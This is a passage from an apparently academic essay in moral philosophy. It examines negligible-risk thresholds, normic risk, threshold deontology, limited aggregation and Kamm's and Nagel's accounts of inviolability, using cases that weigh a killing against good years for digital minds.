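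Smith illustrates a difficulty for both versions with a pile of 10 million indistinguishable pills, all painkillers except one, which is deadly. The chance of handing the friend the deadly pill is one in 10 million, so the agent may ignore it. (Smith's paper gives this as 0.00000001, which has one zero too many.) Now suppose that ten of the pills are deadly. If poisoning the friend counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and the agent must not hand over a pill. If each deadly pill counts as a separate outcome, the probability of each is still below the threshold, and the agent may hand one over.

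An agent who groups equally bad outcomes would treat the ten deadly pills as one outcome. Suppose instead that the first deadly pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. These outcomes differ in value, so the agent would have to list them separately and could ignore them all. Handing over a pill would then be forbidden in the original case but permitted in this one, although more lives are at stake.

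Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is even worse. The painkillers then count separately too, and every one of the 10 million outcomes falls below the threshold. Once the agent sets them all aside, she has no outcomes left to calculate an expected value from, so the theory fails.

Lee-Stronach avoids the collapse by making the threshold relative. An outcome is negligible only if it is much less likely than the likeliest outcome of the same act, so at least one outcome always counts. But Barrington shows that the verdicts can still depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. Suppose an act is safe with probability 0.998 and violates a duty with probability 0.002, and an outcome is negligible if it is less than 0.003 times as likely as the likeliest one. The violation is about 0.002 times as likely as safety, so the agent may ignore it. If the agent instead divides safety into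 two equally likely outcomes, say by whether an unrelated coin lands heads or tails, the violation is about 0.004 times as likely as each of them, so it is no longer negligible and the act is forbidden.

### Risk as abnormality

According to Smith, the problem arises because probability can be divided. Suppose someone spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80 per cent chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second averages about 0.0002. A person who ignored the risk in each of the 3,600 seconds because it was so small would ignore the entire 80 per cent risk.

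He therefore proposes to identify negligible risks by a different measure, *normic risk*, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be. The more explanation an outcome would need, the lower its normic risk. A fatal accident on a short drive would need an explanation, such as tampered brakes or the driver losing consciousness. Infection in the ward would need no special explanation, and neither would infection in any particular second there.

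Smith gives outcomes ranks of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. If ab(X) is the rank of X, then

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y),

because "X or Y" needs only as much explanation as the easier of the two. An outcome is negligible if its rank is above the threshold. Probabilities still supply the weights for the outcomes that remain.

Every act has at least one outcome with rank 0, so the whole list of outcomes can never be negligible. When the agent hands over a pill at random, there is one outcome for each pill. The pills are all alike, so every outcome has rank 0 and the agent may ignore none of them. If ten of the 10 million pills are deadly, handing one over scores (−0.000001, 0), which is lower than the score for leaving the friend with a headache. The level of detail can still affect the verdict, but Smith proves that every decision can be described in enough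 detail that adding more makes no difference.

Normic risk treats lotteries and accidents differently, so it can favour the more dangerous of two options. Suppose one machine benefits digital minds but kills its technician if a random number generator picks one particular number out of a billion. That result would need no special explanation, so the agent can't ignore the risk, and the machine is forbidden at every n. A second machine gives the same benefits but kills the technician only if three safety systems fail at once, with a probability of one in 10 million. That failure would need considerable explanation, so the agent may be able to ignore the risk. The technician is a hundred times safer with the first machine and might reasonably ask why the agent may run only the second.

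### Barrington's objections

Barrington wrote before Smith's paper appeared, and he criticizes the practice of ignoring low-probability outcomes. Some of his objections also apply to normic risk.

In his first case, two military commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a probability of 0.004 of going astray. The commanders may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians, so he may not fire. The second commander's will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, each with a probability of 0.002, so he may ignore both possibilities and fire. Smith's measure avoids this result because splitting a malfunction into two equally normal ones leaves each as normal as the original.

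In another case, a clinician may ignore risks below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. She has mixed a chemical into another dose, which turns it pink and raises the risk to one in a million. Since both risks are below the threshold, she may inject either dose. Lowering the threshold to between the two risks correctly favours the ordinary dose, but the problem returns when an even safer vaccine arrives. If she lowers the threshold again to favour the new vaccine, she must rank the ordinary dose below no vaccine, although she previously ranked it above. Normic risk doesn't obviously help, because a fatal reaction might need a great deal of explanation with either dose.

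Ignoring an outcome also means ignoring how bad it is. If the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is negligible, it seems to remain negligible in a car that would set off the world's nuclear warheads on impact. Smith can lower the threshold when the stakes are high, but the agent would then have to consider ordinary accidents as well.

Preferring any option that is at least as good as its rival in every eventuality would not break all such ties. Barrington gives a counterexample in which a surgeon can implant either of two devices to treat a patient's depression. Each would cure her in a different, equally likely half of the normal cases. Both have a 0.002 chance of paralysing her, but only the second would still cure her depression if it did. The second is clearly the better choice, but it isn't at least as good in every eventuality, because the first works in some cases where the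 second does not.

In Barrington's last case, a trumpeter has promised not to play while her housemate is at home. He sleeps at home on one random night a year, and the threshold for ignoring a possibility is 1 in 350, so she may ignore the possibility that he is in. A rich friend then offers her a billion dollars if the housemate is at home, in exchange for a penny if he isn't. Because she is ignoring the possibility that he is at home, she considers only the loss of a penny. Using a separate threshold for each act doesn't help if the friend offers a trumpet that comes with the bet, since a single act then combines playing and betting.

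Smith's measure would lead to a different result here, because the housemate's presence on a random night needs no explanation and so is not negligible. But accidents raise the same problem. A driver who ignores fatal crashes has no reason to buy insurance to compensate a victim's family. If she takes crashes into account, she has to stay at home. A responsible driver drives and buys insurance, and neither calculation supports doing both.

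Barrington's alternative, *Filtered Maximization*, applies the limit to acts. The agent first excludes every act that is too likely to violate a duty, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. The calculation includes every outcome of the remaining acts, so the clinician has a reason to prefer the ordinary dose and the driver has a reason to buy insurance. The first step excludes S(n) whatever the value of n. The approach still needs a limit, and someone has to decide whether it applies to each of the government's two policies or to both together.

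### A small risk to each of many people

A policy can carry a tiny risk for each person and still be almost certain to kill someone. Suppose a new power grid for digital minds gives each of N = 50 million residents an independent probability of p = one in 10 million of a fatal electric shock. The expected number of deaths is five, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 0.993.

If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the risk to any given resident is a thousandth of the limit, but the probability that someone dies is almost 1. Applying the limit to the probability that someone dies rules out the grid and probably most roads and hospitals. If the limit applies to each resident's risk instead, a large enough gain can justify the grid.

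Huemer discusses the second option as a view about individual rights, under which nobody may impose a risk above t on any particular person. This view allows the government to adopt both policies if they endanger different people. If they endanger the same person, her combined risk is about 0.00018 and the conflict returns, though such cases are less common.

Random selection is a more serious problem for this view. Suppose the researcher in the standard case uses a machine that picks one of 20,000 people by lot and kills that person at once. Each person's risk is 1 in 20,000, half the limit. A large enough n would therefore justify running the machine, even though it is certain to kill someone.

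In Huemer's own example, the limit is 10 per cent. A soldier can end a just war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by having a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, which would kill a million innocent people. The computer exposes each inhabitant to a risk of only 10 per cent, so under this limit the soldier would have to destroy a city.

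Normic risk gives the right answer for the lottery machine, because the death of whoever it picks would need no special explanation. The power grid is a harder case. If a fatal shock would be abnormal enough to ignore for each resident, then by Smith's rule for "or", a fatal shock to at least one of the 50 million is equally abnormal, and the planners may ignore it too, although its probability is 99.3 per cent. If instead a death somewhere on so large a grid would be normal, then by the same rule at least one resident's death must be just as normal, and since the residents are alike, so must every resident's. No resident's risk is then negligible, and it is hard to see how an engineer could connect even a single house.

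Smith acknowledges that his theory can classify a highly probable outcome as negligible, which troubles him. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high. But if one resident's death counts under a threshold, so does every other resident's, and the grid is then forbidden no matter how many good years it would provide.

### Finite weights and bounded gains

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has the weight p × W. Let W be a billion good years. A risk of one in 10 million then weighs 100 good years, and the grid is justified if it provides more than 5 billion good years. The government's policies weigh 90,000 good years each and about 180,000 together, so the verdicts on each and on both no longer conflict. The drawback is that S(n) is justified once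 n passes a billion. Huemer accepts this and doubts that any evidence supports an absolute ban over a very strong but finite reason.

If the value of welfare is bounded, R can be ranked highest at every n while small risks are still allowed. Let L be the limit on the total value of welfare, and let each killing subtract 10,000 × L. No welfare gain can then outweigh a killing that is certain to happen. A killing with probability p has an expected badness of 10,000 × p × L, which a gain can outweigh only if p is below 1 in 10,000, a threshold that follows from the values themselves.

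This also resolves the conflict between the two policies. Each has an expected badness of 0.9 × L, so one of them is worth adopting if its benefit is greater than that. The remaining possible benefit is then less than 0.1 × L, which is too little to justify the other. The government may adopt the second policy only if it has not adopted the first, so Huemer's principle about two rights does not apply.

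But existing welfare also uses up the scale, as in the diary example. If a world already contains enormous numbers of happy digital minds, further gains justify hardly any risk to a human life. The official in such a world might have to slow the cars to walking pace.

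## Thresholds and limits on adding up small gains

Under Huemer's finite weights, the agent may kill the woman once the gains exceed a billion good years. Many philosophers who believe in constraints also think a killing can be permissible when enough is at stake, but their claim is about what people may do, not how good the outcomes are.

### Constraints that give way

People who doubt that moral constraints are absolute are usually thinking of catastrophes. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent man. Absolutists say that torturing him is still wrong, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many people find this absurd. According to *threshold deontology*, a constraint holds only until the consequences of obeying it become bad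 enough. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, torturing the man is wrong when it would save two people but permissible when it would save a thousand.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore is a prominent defender of this view. As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore thinks that a normally forbidden act becomes permissible, and perhaps even required, beyond the threshold. If it is only permissible, the agent may still refuse.

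In the standard case, let T be the threshold in good years. The agent may choose S(n) if n is greater than T, but not otherwise. T can be much higher than the point at which S(n) becomes the better outcome. Suppose a thousand good years would make up for the killing and the woman's lost years, and T is a billion. S(500,000) is then a better outcome than R, but it is still forbidden. However, if all welfare counts towards the threshold, S(1,000,000,001) is permissible, and raising T only increases the number of good years needed.

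### Alexander's objections

Larry Alexander argues that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If saving a thousand lives justifies torturing a man, it is unclear why nine hundred would not be enough, or why two thousand should not be required. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes his worry that thresholds are alien additions to deontology, which cannot escape counterexamples without them.

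A defender could say that the threshold is vague, which would explain why nobody can state the number. She could also deny that the threshold is an addition to the theory. On this view, people have a duty not to torture and a duty to save lives, and the duty to save lives becomes more stringent as the number of lives grows. The threshold is the point where it becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture. This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it treats the constraint against torture as if its strength was always finite.

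Alexander's other objections concern cases near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger. Someone could pull one more person into danger and then be permitted to kill an innocent person to save all thousand. The victim would lose her protection because somebody endangered a bystander who had been safe.

It is also unclear how an agent should reason past the threshold. Suppose that killing one person would save a thousand, and killing a second would save two more. If only consequences matter past the threshold, the agent should kill the second person too, although nobody may normally kill one person to save two. Alexander complains that threshold deontology treats potential victims as "expendable resources" beyond the threshold. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* quotes this complaint and replies that the constraint still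 applies there, even when infringing it is permissible. Each killing could therefore still need its own justification.

On a sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. This avoids a single cut-off for every wrong, but it brings the view close to consequentialism. Suppose people may harm someone only to produce more than twenty million times as much good. Killing the woman, who loses fifty good years, is then permissible once n exceeds a billion. A consequentialist who gave twenty million times as much weight to harm they personally caused would reach the same verdict and disagree only about the reason for it.

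### Counting only averted harm

Alexander describes Moore's threshold as easier to reach by averting horrible consequences than by making people quite well off. A stricter version would count only averted harm. The good years in S(n) would then not count towards the threshold, so the agent would not be permitted to kill the woman at any n. But torturing a man to stop a nuclear explosion could still be permissible.

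This restriction works best if S(n) would create new minds. If the agent refrains, those minds never exist, so refraining harms none of them. With existing minds, it is harder to separate benefits from averted harms. Death harms the woman largely by depriving her of fifty good years, and a digital mind whose owner will delete it tonight could lose just as many. If the experiment's results would keep twenty million such minds running for that long, the experiment would avert twenty million deaths and provide a billion good years.

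The restriction gives the right result in the standard case because nobody faces deletion. But a company that wanted to run the experiment could create twenty million minds and arrange to delete them unless it went ahead. This is a much larger version of Alexander's problem of pulling one more person into danger.

The restriction is also implausible for minor constraints. If pure benefits could never justify infringing any constraint, it would be wrong to read one line of a stranger's diary even to give digital minds a billion good years. A defender who lets benefits justify minor intrusions has to say how grave a wrong must be before benefits can no longer justify it, and a critic can then bring back the argument from small steps.

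### A life against headaches

Under a threshold that includes all welfare, a trillion trivial benefits count as much as a smaller number of large ones with the same total. *Limited aggregation*, also called partial aggregation, restricts which benefits go into the total.

Discussions of limits on adding up small gains often start from the claim that people should save one life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache. Smith notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls this claim "obviously true". Lexical priority for lives would explain the claim, but it would also require saving one life over preventing any number of cases of paralysis. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, says that many people would rather save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than save one person from death.

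Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should come before saving a young adult's life, but that preventing headaches should not, however many there were. About 31 per cent put the life first in both cases, and 4 per cent thought that preventing enough of either harm should come first. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative.

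*On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Frances Kamm with first outlining this kind of position. Voorhoeve notes that Kamm makes relevance depend on context, so that paraplegia can be weighed against death in some decisions but not in others.

Voorhoeve's version, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", works as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
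3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
4. The agent should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve counts a claim as relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it before the strongest competing claim. Suppose a man has a medicine that could prevent his paraplegia or save a stranger's life. Giving it to the stranger would be admirable, but he may use it himself, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If it would only prevent a headache, he must give it to the stranger, so headaches are not relevant to death, however many people have them.

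### Norcross and Horton

Norcross (1998) argues that ordinary moral beliefs imply that enough headaches outweigh a death. He claims that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. He also claims that all five million running that risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive, one person dying is better than five million people having the headache.

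A limited aggregationist who applies the test of relevance to outcomes can reject the second comparison, because about five deaths are worse than any number of headaches. But each of the five million might prefer the tiny risk to a day's headache, in which case she overrides what they all want for themselves. If she applies the test to each person's risk instead, she can reject the first comparison, because a one in a million risk of death gives someone only a very weak claim against a person facing certain death. But then she would save one person and let about five others die. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) examines how to extend limited aggregation to risks like these.

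Joe Horton's objection concerns series of choices. Suppose you can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, with a minute risk of killing somebody else. This seems permissible, just as driving to the pharmacy for aspirin is. But enough repetitions could cure an enormous number of headaches and kill one person, and limited aggregation forbids bringing about that outcome in a single act.

Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem arises even without risk. Suppose that twenty arms count for more than one life, and twenty fingers for more than one arm, but that no number of fingers counts for more than a life. An agent then faces three choices about different groups of people:

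| Day | The agent saves | The agent could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows the agent's principles. Over the three days, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when she could have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. If she faced a single choice between these two totals, she would have to choose the larger.

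Wu defends limited aggregation by arguing that a series of required choices can lead to a result that would not be required in a single choice. It seems you must endure one extra second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but you are not morally required to endure decades of agony, one second at a time. This reply is less convincing in the three-day case, because the agent gives up nothing of her own. If she knows on Monday what is coming, it is hard to see why she shouldn't plan for the whole week.

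*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* argues that limited aggregationists can accept another result that Horton considers fatal to their view. On some versions of limited aggregation, two groups that would each lose to a separate rival group can win when they are combined and compared with both rivals together. The three-day example has the same structure, with three groups on each side.

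### A trillion small gains and one enormous gain

Voorhoeve applies his principle to public decisions about naturally occurring harms, so applying it to a killing goes further than he does. Still, the woman's claim not to be killed is presumably at least as strong as a claim to be rescued. How well the principle protects her depends on how S(n) distributes the gains.

First, suppose a trillion digital minds each gain a minute of mild pleasure. If we generously count this as a minute of good life, the total is about 1.9 million good years, enough to cross a threshold of a million. But the woman would lose fifty good years, about 26 million times as much as any one mind would gain. Nobody may let a stranger die for a minute of mild pleasure, so none of the minds' claims is relevant. The agent must refrain, however many minds are added.

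Suppose one mind gains a trillion good years, twenty billion times what the woman loses. Besides the size of the gain, Voorhoeve counts how badly off people would otherwise be, which favours the woman if the mind is already flourishing. But he gives neither factor lexical priority, and says that a large gain can give someone moderately well off a stronger claim than a smaller gain gives someone badly off. If the mind's gain is large enough, its claim passes the test of relevance and outweighs hers.

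It could even make her claim irrelevant. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest claim against it. The woman's claim then wouldn't count against the mind's, however many similar victims there were. Her claim is relevant under Voorhoeve's own test, because she may presumably keep her life instead of giving it up for a stranger's extra years, but one life of fifty years still weighs far less than a trillion years.

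*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar case. A very long-lived being has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes each morning, and a doctor can either cure it permanently or spare another patient several days of torture-level suffering. If the being will live for a trillion years, its blurry mornings may together give it a stronger claim than the patient's. If it will live a hundred times as long, and claims a hundred times weaker than the strongest are irrelevant, limited aggregation implies that the doctor should cure it even if infinitely many patients are suffering. This makes the utility monster a worse problem for limited aggregation than for utilitarianism, which would count all the patients.

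### Weakening the single enormous claim

Both cases assume that benefits within one life add up without limit. Temkin (2009) argues in *Aggregation within lives* that this is often deeply implausible. He discusses a "Single Life Repugnant Conclusion", first considered by J. M. E. McTaggart, that a long enough life barely worth living would be better than a much shorter, excellent one. But the years in S(n) are good, so it is less strange to think that a trillion of them are far better than fifty.

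The forum post recommends comparing moments of people's lives instead of whole lives. A few minutes of blurry vision are trivial beside a moment of torture, however often they recur. But this method doesn't protect the woman, because a killing can be quick and painless, and she loses fifty years of ordinary good moments. None of these is worth more than a good moment in the digital mind's life, and the mind has far more of them to gain.

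A cap on the strength of any one claim works better. Suppose each claim is capped at eighty good years, about a human lifetime, and the woman's claim to fifty years is then multiplied by ten because the agent would be killing her. Her claim is worth 500, so a single mind cannot outweigh it, even with a trillion years to gain. But seven minds can, since their capped claims total 560. A programmer could therefore get around the cap by dividing the trillion years among seven copies. The cap also leaves the agent with no reason to give one mind a trillion good years rather than give another eighty, even when neither choice harms anyone.

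Efficient minds could also reach the cap with few resources. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, defines a utility monster by how strongly its well-being responds to resources, not by how large its total well-being is. A cap on each claim would not stop someone from supporting a great many such monsters.

If the woman's claim is multiplied by two hundred, it is worth 10,000. A claim capped at eighty is less than a hundredth of that, so under the rule of a hundredth, no number of digital minds can outweigh her. But the claims of people whose lives are in danger are also capped at eighty, so the agent could not kill her even to save a million people. If the multiplier were small enough to make their claims relevant, just over a hundred of them would be enough to outweigh hers. On these assumptions, the threshold cannot be set at a thousand lives.

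A bar on pure benefits would treat saving lives differently from adding good years to lives that are already secure. Together with the cap and a modest multiplier, it would forbid the agent from choosing S(n) at any n but allow a killing that saves enough people. But the bar is hard to justify in Voorhoeve's terms. Someone who may use his own medicine to avoid paraplegia may presumably also keep a drug that would give him a trillion good years, so his claim to those years passes the test of relevance.

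John Halstead objects that limited aggregation is ad hoc if its only justification is that it gives the verdicts people want. Voorhoeve answers that a principle should fit confident judgments about cases and also cohere with deeper moral ideals. The bar fits the judgment that S(n) is wrong, but it still needs an ideal to support it. The bar also doesn't stop the company from getting around the restriction to averted harm. With a multiplier of ten, the company would need to threaten only seven minds with deletion.

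## Inviolability as a status rather than a quantity of value

Someone who wants to forbid killing the woman for added good years, but allow some killings that avert a catastrophe, needs an ideal that explains the difference. Inviolability is the natural candidate, but it raises a puzzle even in cases without digital minds. Suppose a rival laboratory is about to kill five women in pointless experiments, and the agent can stop it only by killing a sixth. If such killings are so terrible, it seems the agent should commit one to prevent five. Yet many people who believe in dignity think the agent may not do so.

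*Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* (Burri, 2016) gives a version with a runaway trolley. A killer has tied five people to the track, and a bystander on a bridge can save them only by pushing a massive man in front of the trolley. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying this verdict the *paradox of deontology*.

### Promoting dignity and respecting it

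Lexical priority makes the puzzle worse. Killing the sixth woman scores (−1, 0) for dignity and welfare, and standing by scores (−5, 0). The killing ranks higher, even if it deprived digital minds of a trillion good years. An agent who has to bring about the highest dignity score must therefore kill her. Giving each violation a finite badness p leads to the same result. Killing one person to prevent five killings avoids a net badness of 4p, so the case for killing her gets stronger as p increases.

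Nozick called a theory that aims to minimise total rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". His own side constraints instead exclude any act that would violate someone's rights from an agent's permissible options, so the agent does not weigh committing one killing against preventing five.

Nagel (2008), in *The Value of Inviolability*, describes the difference using two kinds of principle. If murder is bad in an *agent-neutral* sense, everyone has a reason to minimise the number of murders, whoever commits them. If murder is wrong in an *agent-relative* sense, each person must not commit it, but this does not directly determine what they must do to prevent murders by others. Nagel thinks that rights, if they are basic, must be agent-relative.

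Naming a better value to promote does not help to defend constraints. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, credit Samuel Scheffler with seeing that consequentialists can adopt any value that a defender of constraints proposes. If the defender objects that killing the sixth woman shows disrespect for persons, consequentialists can agree that disrespect is very bad and recommend one act of disrespect to prevent five. McNaughton and Rawling call this the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner".

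Some philosophers have looked for an explanation in the agent, who would be a killer in one case and only a bystander in the other. Voorhoeve (2009), in *Frances Kamm*, an interview with the philosopher, records why she rejects this. Suppose a man has set a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now stop it only by killing someone else. He will be a killer either way, and killing the sixth person would reduce the number of his own victims, but it still seems wrong. (One could reply that people should attend to what they do now rather than to their total, but that would need an explanation too.)

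Voorhoeve suggests to Kamm that caring about something need not mean producing as much of it as possible. Someone who drops a close friend to make time for two new ones does not show that she cares deeply about friendship. Kamm answers that rights are different, because an agent who can protect either one person or five others from the same violation, without mistreating anyone, should protect the five. The number of violations matters, so the prohibition on killing the sixth woman needs some other basis.

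### What others may do to a person

Kamm bases restrictions on harming some people to help others on the potential victims. *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (Kamm, 1992) connects these restrictions with the idea that a person is an end in herself, and Kamm develops the account in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996). As Burri explains it, inviolability is part of a person's moral status, which determines how others ought to treat her. The fewer the circumstances in which others may harm her without her consent, the more inviolable she is.

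Nagel took up Kamm's proposal in "Personal Rights and Public Space" (1995) and again in the later chapter. He stresses that inviolability, unlike happiness or freedom, does not depend on how things go for someone. A murderer wrongs his victim because she is inviolable, and killing her does not take that status away.

If the agent refrains from killing the sixth woman, the rival laboratory kills five people, but all six remain people whom nobody may kill for such a purpose. If killing her were permissible, everyone would be someone whom others may kill whenever this reduces the number of killings. That includes the five whom the agent would save and people with no connection to either laboratory. Wrongful killings do not lower anyone's status, but the permission would lower everyone's, even if nobody ever used it.

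Forbidding the only available rescue does not mean approving of the murders, either. Burri gives the analogy of forbidding a student to cheat on an exam, which does not imply that it was all right not to study or that there is nothing wrong with failing.

This is a good answer to the charge that the bar defeats its own purpose. If its purpose were to keep the number of killings low, it would be odd to let five happen for the sake of avoiding one. But if the bar expresses what people may do to one another, killing the sixth woman does nothing to advance that purpose, because it makes nobody more inviolable. Showing that the bar is not self-defeating is still some way from showing that it exists. The full argument goes roughly like this:

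1. A person is more inviolable the fewer purposes there are for which others may kill her.
2. If people may kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone is less inviolable than if they may not.
3. Being more inviolable means having a higher moral status.
4. People have this higher status.
5. Therefore, nobody may kill one person to prevent five killings.

Steps 1 and 2 mainly spell out what "inviolable" means. Critics have attacked the claims that people have this status and that it is a higher one.

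### Having a status and its being good to have

Nagel argues that people have this status in the 1995 article, which McNaughton and Rawling quote. He reasons that "we would all be worse off if there were no rights" and concludes that there are rights. He admits that this is a curious way to argue, since a claim is not generally true just because it would be better if it were. But he thinks the argument may be acceptable in ethics, where the conclusion is moral rather than factual.

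McNaughton and Rawling are not persuaded by Nagel's argument, because something can be good without existing. The absence of suffering is good, for example, but there is plenty of suffering. Something's value can give people a reason to bring it about, but nobody can make persons inviolable, just as nobody can escape a constraint by deciding to ignore it. They also find it hard to say why people would be worse off without rights, since there would then be no rights to violate. Nagel concedes that his argument may look circular, because the good that a morality without rights leaves out seems to be just the existence of rights. He replies that explaining any fundamental moral idea means looking at the same thing in a different way.

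Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes Nagel's remark that, given the choice, he would accept a significantly higher risk of being murdered rather than lose his right not to be murdered. In the case of the six women, if none of them knows whether she will be one of the five or the sixth, each has a five-in-six chance of dying if the agent may not kill and a one-in-six chance if the agent does. A woman who prefers the prohibition at those odds cares a great deal about being inviolable, but her preference is not evidence that she is. Many people in her position would presumably choose the better odds.

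An argument from the goodness of inviolability would also imply that some permissible acts are wrong. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track where it will kill one. If diverting it were wrong, everyone would be more inviolable. So if people had whatever status was highest, the bystander would have to let the five die. When Voorhoeve asks Kamm why people shouldn't make themselves more inviolable in this way, she answers that they cannot make their own status: "Given what we are, we either have it or we don't."

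Kamm's version therefore starts from what people are like, which makes it less vulnerable than Nagel's. But she cannot yet say what about people gives them the status. She suspects it has something to do with their rationality, and she infers that she must have some conception of the person because her judgments about cases express it.

Warren Quinn gives a fuller answer, which Burri quotes. A person's body and mind are parts of him, so it is fitting that he has the main say over what others do to them. If others could kill him whenever that was best for everyone, he would be only "a cell in the collective whole". This explains why inviolability suits beings with aims of their own and would make little sense for a jug. But having the main say over one's body is very close to being inviolable, so anyone who doubts one will probably doubt the other. Quinn's answer makes the status easier to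 understand, but it doesn't give a sceptic an independent reason to believe in it.

### Being safe from sacrifice and being owed rescue

Even if people can be more or less inviolable, more inviolability might not mean a higher status overall. Voorhoeve raises with Kamm an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that as people become more inviolable, they lose "saveability", which depends on what others may or must do to save them. If the agent may kill the sixth woman, others may sacrifice any one of the six to save five people, but they may also sacrifice someone else to save her and four others. It is not obvious why only the first permission should affect her dignity. *The Coptown Case* (2015) is more sceptical still, and denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted in the utilitarian calculation.

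Kamm replies that saveability reflects a person's status only if it measures what others should do for her as an individual. How many people an agent may kill to save a thousand depends on the size of the group being saved. Someone might give up a valuable jug to keep a large collection of knick-knacks, but this would not show that any one knick-knack is precious. A better test would be how great a loss, short of death, one may impose on someone else to save a single drowning person.

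Voorhoeve answers that we can infer something about the value of each knick-knack from their number. If it takes twenty of them to justify giving up the jug, each is presumably worth less than if it takes two. Similarly, a person seems more inviolable if others may kill her only to save more than twenty people than if they may kill her to save two. Kamm is not sure that the numbers matter in this way. She refers to Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that one should compare the victim's loss with the loss of each other person separately.

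This reply may weaken Kamm's position more than it helps. Suppose a morality allows killing one person to prevent five killings, but not to prevent one. Compared with each of the five separately, the woman who would be killed is as well protected as she would be under a complete ban, since nobody may kill her for any one of them. If numbers are irrelevant to status, it is hard to see how permission to kill her for five lowers her status. Kamm could say that this morality is mistaken because, on Thomson's view, nobody may add up the five claims. But then Thomson's rule about adding up claims forbids the killing, and the appeal to status is no longer needed.

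Michael Otsuka makes a related objection, which Burri tries to answer. Authority over one's own life seems to include a right to defend it as well as a claim against interference. Otsuka suggests that people's authority might therefore increase if others could use bystanders to protect them, as long as the protection was large enough compared with the harm. Killing one bystander to save several people from murder could then increase everyone's authority over their own lives.

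Burri answers by analogy with states. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century legal theorist, thought a state could wage war on an attacker but could not force neutral states to take part. A sovereign state has exclusive authority within its territory, and would lose some of it if neighbours could seize its resources to fight off an invader. An attacker is different because it has chosen to violate another state's authority and can avoid retaliation by leaving others alone. By the same reasoning, a right to use innocent bystanders would reduce people's authority over themselves.

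The analogy supports Burri's claim about what sovereignty is. It is less convincing as an account of what people should want, since a small country with an aggressive neighbour might gladly give up some exclusive authority if its allies could then cross neutral territory to defend it. Burri accepts something like this. People who value running their own lives also care about whether anyone actually interferes with them, so protecting several lives can sometimes justify a smaller intrusion on someone else.

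Saveability is a less serious rival in the standard case, where nobody needs saving. Permitting S(n) would make everyone a person whom others may kill to add good years to lives that are already good. It would also make everyone a possible beneficiary of such killings, but that is a much less plausible part of anyone's dignity than a claim to rescue.

### How inviolable people are

Neither Kamm nor Nagel thinks that people are completely inviolable. Nagel allows that rights may give way at a high threshold, but points out that this does not turn them into ordinary values to promote. Even if saving a thousand people from torture would justify torturing one, the badness of torture alone cannot explain why saving two would not justify it.

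Kamm expects limits because she thinks rationality is not the only thing that matters about people. Burri reports that Kamm also describes a person as a feeling creature who cares whether she lives or dies. This supports a concern for what happens to people as well as for how others may treat them, and the first concern may sometimes be stronger. Burri gives an easy case in which someone can save five people from a murderer by stepping on a stranger's toes.

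The protection also depends on how the harm comes about. To explain the side-track case, Kamm proposes that it is permissible for a greater good to cause a lesser harm, but not for people to harm someone as a means to that good. In the side-track case, turning the trolley away saves the five, and the one person's death is a further result. In the bridge case, the trolley stops because it hits the man. In the standard case, the experiment that kills the woman produces the gains, so S(n) resembles pushing the man from the bridge. If she died only as a result of the minds' good years, Kamm's principle might not protect her in the same way.

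### Whether the status matters because it is valuable

Nagel wants to explain the agent-relative prohibition on killing by the agent-neutral value of inviolability. If inviolability matters because it is valuable, a large enough gain might outweigh it. If it matters for some other reason, a defender has to say why anyone should honour it when doing so makes the outcome worse.

The threat from large gains is less direct than it looks. Let V be the value of people's being inviolable, w the welfare that the woman loses, and p the further badness of violating her. One might expect S(n) to become better once n exceeds V + w + p. But the killing does not destroy V, because the woman is just as inviolable under S(n) as under R. So

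value of S(n) − value of R = (V + n − w − p) − V = n − (w + p).

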